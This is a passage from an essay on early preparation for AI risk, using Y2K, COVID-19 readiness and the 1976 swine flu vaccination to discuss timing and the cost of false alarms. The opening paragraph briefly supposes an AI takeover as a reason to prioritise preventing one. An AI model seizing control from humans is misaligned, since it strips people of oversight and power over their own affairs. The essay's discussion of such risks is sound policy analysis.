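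People who share Vinding's doubts about a growth explosion will think much of this premature. Others may object that the list is too long. If AI takes over, it will hardly matter how humans had decided to share power among themselves, so perhaps everyone should work on preventing a takeover first. That argument is strong if a takeover is likely and more people could help prevent one. It is weaker for a constitutional lawyer, who may know a lot about limiting the power of governments and nothing about computer science. Another worry is that rules made before anyone understands the technology will be bad, which is a reason to prefer early rules that later governments can change.

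### The year 2000 and early 2020

The year-2000 computer problem is a well-known case of early preparation. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. The engineer Peter de Jager warned about this in Computerworld magazine in 1993, more than six years ahead. In 1999 the US Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the problem. Little went wrong when the date arrived. One of the more serious failures was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

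The Y2K repairs were probably necessary, and programmers found and fixed many real faults. Some of the money was probably wasted, though nobody can say how much. Many people concluded that Y2K had been a false alarm. They could point to countries such as Italy and Russia, which spent much less and also avoided disaster. But those countries may have relied less on computers, and they benefited from repairs that software companies had already made for customers elsewhere.

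Conditions for preparing for the Y2K bug were unusually good. Everyone knew the date, engineers understood the fault, and they could set a test computer's clock forward to see what broke. Efficacy was therefore high at every level, from programmers to heads of government. AI risk has no known date and no complete remedy, so the success of the Y2K preparations is a poor guide to how people will respond to AI.

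The coronavirus outbreak in early 2020 allowed far less time. Lammers and colleagues note that recorded infections in the United States rose from a few dozen to 200,000 during March, and that late that month one in four Americans still opposed social distancing. People misjudged the growth of the virus, but they also had few useful things they could do. Many Americans with symptoms could not get a test because the government's test kit was faulty and approval of alternatives was slow. With cases doubling every three days, a 15-day delay meant 32 times as many infections.

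South Korea had begun preparing years earlier. After an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, killed 38 people there in 2015, it changed the law so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. In December 2019 its health officials rehearsed their response to an imaginary outbreak of an unknown coronavirus. They approved the first COVID-19 test on 4 February, when the country had fewer than 20 confirmed cases. The United States also held a rehearsal in 2019, called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. It revealed shortages of equipment and confusion over who was in charge, but the government had fixed few of these problems when the real pandemic came.

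### The cost of false alarms

A precaution can be worth taking even if the disaster it guards against will probably never happen. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $100 billion loss. Its expected saving exceeds its cost if the chance of the loss without it is above 2%, and by that standard it is worth building. But when the chance is just over 2%, the safeguard will look like a waste of money about 49 times out of 50, because the loss would not have happened anyway.

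Looking foolish after a false alarm also does harm, because people may ignore the next warning. If a false alarm halved the number of people who followed the next instructions, the next safeguard might remove only a quarter of the risk instead of half. The chance of disaster would then have to exceed 4% to justify the same spending.

Some false alarms also do direct harm. In 1976, after a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. Doctors linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, and the government stopped the programme that December. Critics later argued that the government should have stockpiled the vaccine until the virus began to spread. A government could take a similar approach to an AI safeguard that takes 12 months to prepare.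 If design and testing take eight months and cost little, it could start them at one-eighth of the dangerous level and wait until half that level before paying for the expensive final four months.
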